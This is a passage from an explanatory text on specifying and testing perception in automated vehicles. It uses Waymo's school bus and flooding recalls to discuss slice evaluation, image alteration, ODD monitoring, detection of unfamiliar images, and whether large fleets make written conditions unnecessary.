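Two recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, are useful for checking this list of causes. Manufacturers describe the defects behind recalls in reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the explanations are Waymo's own.

In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. The software was designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.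 Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

In this account, the description included the school bus and the cars detected it, but the sensible rule to keep out of the way overrode the equally sensible rule to wait. The gap was in the required behaviour, as it was for the simulated pedestrian who walked beside the crossing.

The flooding recall is similar. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on. More recordings of floods might have improved detection, but the report does not describe detection as the defect.

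Another school bus incident happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had updated the software. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records clear weather, a dry road and daylight. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

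Every environmental attribute had its easiest value that morning. Training data with perfect coverage of rain and darkness would not have helped the car handle the scene, and a check that the car was inside its ODD would have passed.

### Evaluating slices before release

The table of detection scores by distance is an example of slice evaluation. The inputs are a test set with correct answers, the network's outputs and a tag for each property of interest. The team groups the images or objects by tag and calculates a score for each group. This needs no new recordings if the tags already exist. Abrecht and colleagues also recommend it as a check on fairness, since an overall score can hide poor detection of a group that rarely appears in the data.

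The method is limited to properties that somebody thought to tag, and each slice needs enough independent examples for a reliable score.

To find weak groups without tags, a team can use a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Training places a picture of a cyclist near the words "a photo of a cyclist". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

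$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The inputs are the test images, the correct answers and the network's errors. The search then has four steps:

1. The model converts each image, or the part of it around each pedestrian, into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of similar vectors with an unusually high error rate.
3. The program compares each group's average vector with the vectors of many phrases, and lists the phrases that fit this group better than the test set as a whole.
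4. A person looks at the images, decides whether the phrase is right, and collects new examples to test the suspicion.

For the pedestrians pushing bicycles, the search might return a group with a miss rate of 20% and the phrase "a person walking a bike". The team can then turn the phrase into an attribute and a dataset requirement.

The last step is essential because some groups will look weak by chance. If a network misses 3% of pedestrians regardless of group, and 10,000 pedestrians are divided into 500 groups of 20, about ten groups will still have three or more misses, a miss rate of at least 15%. A person can probably find something that the 20 images in such a group have in common, and the team would then spend money recording more images with that feature.

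The search also covers only the images at hand. If the KITTI test set contains hardly any large pickups, the search cannot find a group of them. And since the phrases come from a list, a weakness that is hard to put into words may appear as a group of images with no convincing description.

### Altering recorded scenes

Woodlief and colleagues test scenes that nobody has recorded by changing the road users in existing images. Their program starts from Cityscapes images in which annotators have assigned every pixel to a class, and it can repaint a car or add a car or pedestrian. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, generated videos that changed the weather and kept the road users in place.

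To add a car, it first checks that the image contains a road. It then looks through the other images for a car with a suitable position, perspective and lighting, cuts it out and pastes it in. It makes the same change to the annotation, so the correct answer for the new image is known. If $m$ stands for the change, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its annotation and $f$ for the network, the test is

$$f(m_x(x)) \approx m_y(y)$$

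For a repainted car, $m_y$ does nothing, because a red car and a blue car belong to the same class.

Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 altered images for five perception systems and found significant differences between the expected and actual outputs. They cite over 90 minutes as the time needed to annotate one image of this quality by hand. At that rate, annotating all of them would take 225,000 hours, or more than 110 years of full-time work.

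Some of the differences may be artefacts. If a pasted car has its shadow on the wrong side, for example, the network's error is weak evidence of how it would perform on real streets. Woodlief and colleagues accept fewer possible changes in return for more realistic images, so the program searches for a car from a similar setting.

The method is also limited to the categories in the annotations. Cityscapes has two labels for people, one for pedestrians and one for riders, while nuScenes has seven, including separate labels for adults and children. Woodlief and colleagues would have liked to add crashed vehicles, on the theory that a deformed car is harder to recognise, but Cityscapes has no label for them. The program can therefore produce unusual arrangements of known things, such as a pedestrian in an unexpected part of the road, but not new kinds of things, as electric scooters once were.

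### Checking the conditions while driving

These tests will not find every gap, so developers also need ways to notice the remaining ones on the road. One way is to monitor whether the vehicle is inside its ODD by checking the written statements against current measurements.

In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak apply this to individual parts of an aircraft. In one example, a laser altimeter may operate only below 15 metres and below 10 m/s. The aircraft passes through four states: 10 metres at 5 m/s, 12 metres at 6 m/s, 14 metres at 8 m/s, and 15 metres at 9 m/s. The first three satisfy both constraints. The fourth is not below 15 metres, so the software must stop using the altimeter.

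Reacting at that moment may be too late if another sensor should already be on. Torens and colleagues therefore look one step ahead. For every state the aircraft could reach next, at least one active component must have its constraints satisfied, if such a component exists. Their method finds the smallest set of components that achieves this. They use it to switch between sensors and between networks trained on images from different altitudes. A car could similarly activate a network for dark scenes before entering a tunnel.

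Conditions within the limits are not all equally safe. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a more gradual measure for automated parking. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions, such as rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the detector. While the car is moving, the model uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

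They also use simulated drives to refine the limits. An algorithm sorts the drives into safe and unsafe ones and derives rules from them. People have to check these rules, as the published example shows. For speeds above 56.64 km/h and heavy rain, one rule places fog values up to 2,615 inside the ODD and higher values outside it. The fog attribute is defined as visibility in metres, so under this rule the car could drive fast in heavy rain only if visibility was poor. Two other rules contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain. An engineer would be unlikely to write the first rule or the contradictory pair by hand, and both could arise from gaps in the simulated drives.

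### Why unfamiliar images need a separate check

The ODD monitor examines the conditions and not the image. To detect unfamiliar images, developers can compare each new one with the training data. Comparing pixels directly works badly, so a common approach is to use the numbers that a late layer of the network computes for the image. If $\phi(x)$ is this list of numbers for a new image and $x_i$ are the training images, a simple score is the distance to the nearest one:

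$$u(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

The software raises an alarm if $u(x)$ exceeds a threshold. SMIRK, the open-source braking system, includes a check with the same purpose.

The network's own confidence is not a reliable way to find gaps in the description. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the usual confidence values assume a fixed set of classes, so the network has to divide its confidence among those classes even when an object belongs to none of them. Developers can calibrate the values on familiar data, but the calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data, where a warning is most needed.

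The two checks often disagree, as they should. The table gives examples for the car whose ODD permits dry and wet roads but not snow or ice.

| | Image looks familiar | Image looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions permitted | An adult crosses at dusk in light rain | A man carries a mattress across a dry street at noon |
| Conditions forbidden | The road is icy but looks merely wet | Heavy snow covers the road and the signs |

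Only an ODD monitor with a good estimate of road friction could detect the ice, because the image doesn't show it. The mattress satisfies every statement in the ODD, so only a check of the image could raise an alarm. On ice, the car has to leave the road or stop as soon as it safely can, but for the mattress it may be enough to slow down and rely more on radar.

Both checks make errors. If developers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that delivers 25 images a second will cause 15 false alarms a minute. The software must therefore require several alarms in a row or combine the alarms with other evidence. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but may miss small unfamiliar objects, because a distant scooter, for example, changes only a small part of the image.

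### Returning field reports to the specification

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles in operation so they can check their risk estimates and find new risks as the surroundings change. For a perception function, an observation from the road can lead to a new attribute, a finer value for an existing one, a new dataset requirement or a restriction of the ODD.

Waymo chose the last of these after the flood. On the day of the incident, it excluded additional operating conditions that carried a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this for 3,791 vehicles through weather-related controls and changes to the maps, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026. In the notation used for ODDs, the new entry is roughly

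$$\neg(\text{raised flood risk} \wedge \text{higher-speed road})$$

The attribute is the *risk* of a flood, which Waymo can estimate from the weather before sending a car, so it doesn't have to rely on the car to judge water it has already reached. However, this also means the cars can't use some roads that are dry.

The school bus case shows how much harder it can be to revise behaviour. Waymo released the new software widely in mid-September 2025, and its field monitoring identified the first known incident on 22 September. Engineers traced the behaviour in October and installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the investigation to media reports.

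The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had ceased operations "during these times as requested". Doing so would have restricted the ODD by time of day, much like the exclusion of flood-prone roads.

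NHTSA later began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported it complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry will also try to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents give anyone revising a specification a reason to keep testing the original case after a correction, and to check whether new reports have the same cause. The remote assistant's answer in January suggests that at least one later incident had a different immediate trigger.

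### Whether large fleets make written conditions unnecessary

Some developers now have so much driving data that listing conditions can seem old-fashioned. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the alternative, called a data flywheel or data engine. Cars in operation flag probable errors, annotators correct the labels, and developers retrain the network and install it in the cars, which then flag new errors. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla's data engine had taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and Tesla was aiming for 10 billion as the threshold for safe driving without supervision. Waymo uses a separate "Critic" model to pick out poor driving from over 100 million autonomous miles, and feeds these cases into a simulator for further training.

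At this scale, each of the imaginary events that happen once in 10 million kilometres would occur repeatedly, about 16 times in 100 million miles and about 1,450 times in 9 billion miles. If a model learns which moments to keep, nobody has to think of objects such as sofas in advance. End-to-end learning removes another reason for written detail, because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to write requirements for.

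The car-size experiment supports part of this argument. Besides correcting the average car size, Wang and colleagues trained the German detector further on just ten labelled scenes from the Waymo data. This raised its score from 11.9 to 70.9, compared with 53.3 for the size correction. For training, a few scenes from the new setting can therefore help more than correcting a known difference, and they can help even if nobody has identified that difference.

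A safety claim depends on knowing which conditions matter, because a failure rate is always an average over some mixture of them. Suppose a fleet has one serious failure per 10 million kilometres on clear roads and one per 500,000 in snow. If snow makes up 1% of its driving, the average is about 0.12 failures per million kilometres. In a city where 20% of kilometres are driven in snow, the same software would have 0.48 failures per million, four times as many. Billions of kilometres of driving would make the first figure very precise, but it still wouldn't apply to the second city. To apply the result elsewhere, the manufacturer has to state how much snow each figure includes, which requires an ODD attribute for snow.

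Woodlief and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. Tesla's total is now far beyond that, but its miles were supervised, so a driver could correct the system before an error had consequences. A fleet's miles are also driven with particular versions of the software. According to Waymo's recall report, the feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had existed for some time, but the school bus behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release, so miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed it. It was found about a week after the wide release, while the fleet was driving on public roads with children nearby.

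The developers' practice is less radical than the argument because they use learned selection alongside written conditions. Waymo, which has a large driverless fleet and a learned critic, refers in its flood report to an "approved scope of operation" and changed that scope within a day. Abbaspour and colleagues take end-to-end driving as their main use case but still list weather, light, road type and country among the requirements for a dataset, with test sets built to cover different ODDs.

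To test the stronger claim fairly, developers would select two datasets of the same size from the same fleet, one by written conditions and the other with a learned selector. They would train the same network on each and compare the results for each condition, using recordings that neither method had chosen. If the learned selector's dataset gave better results under every condition, there would be little reason to keep planning training data by hand, though developers would still need a list of conditions to report the test results.
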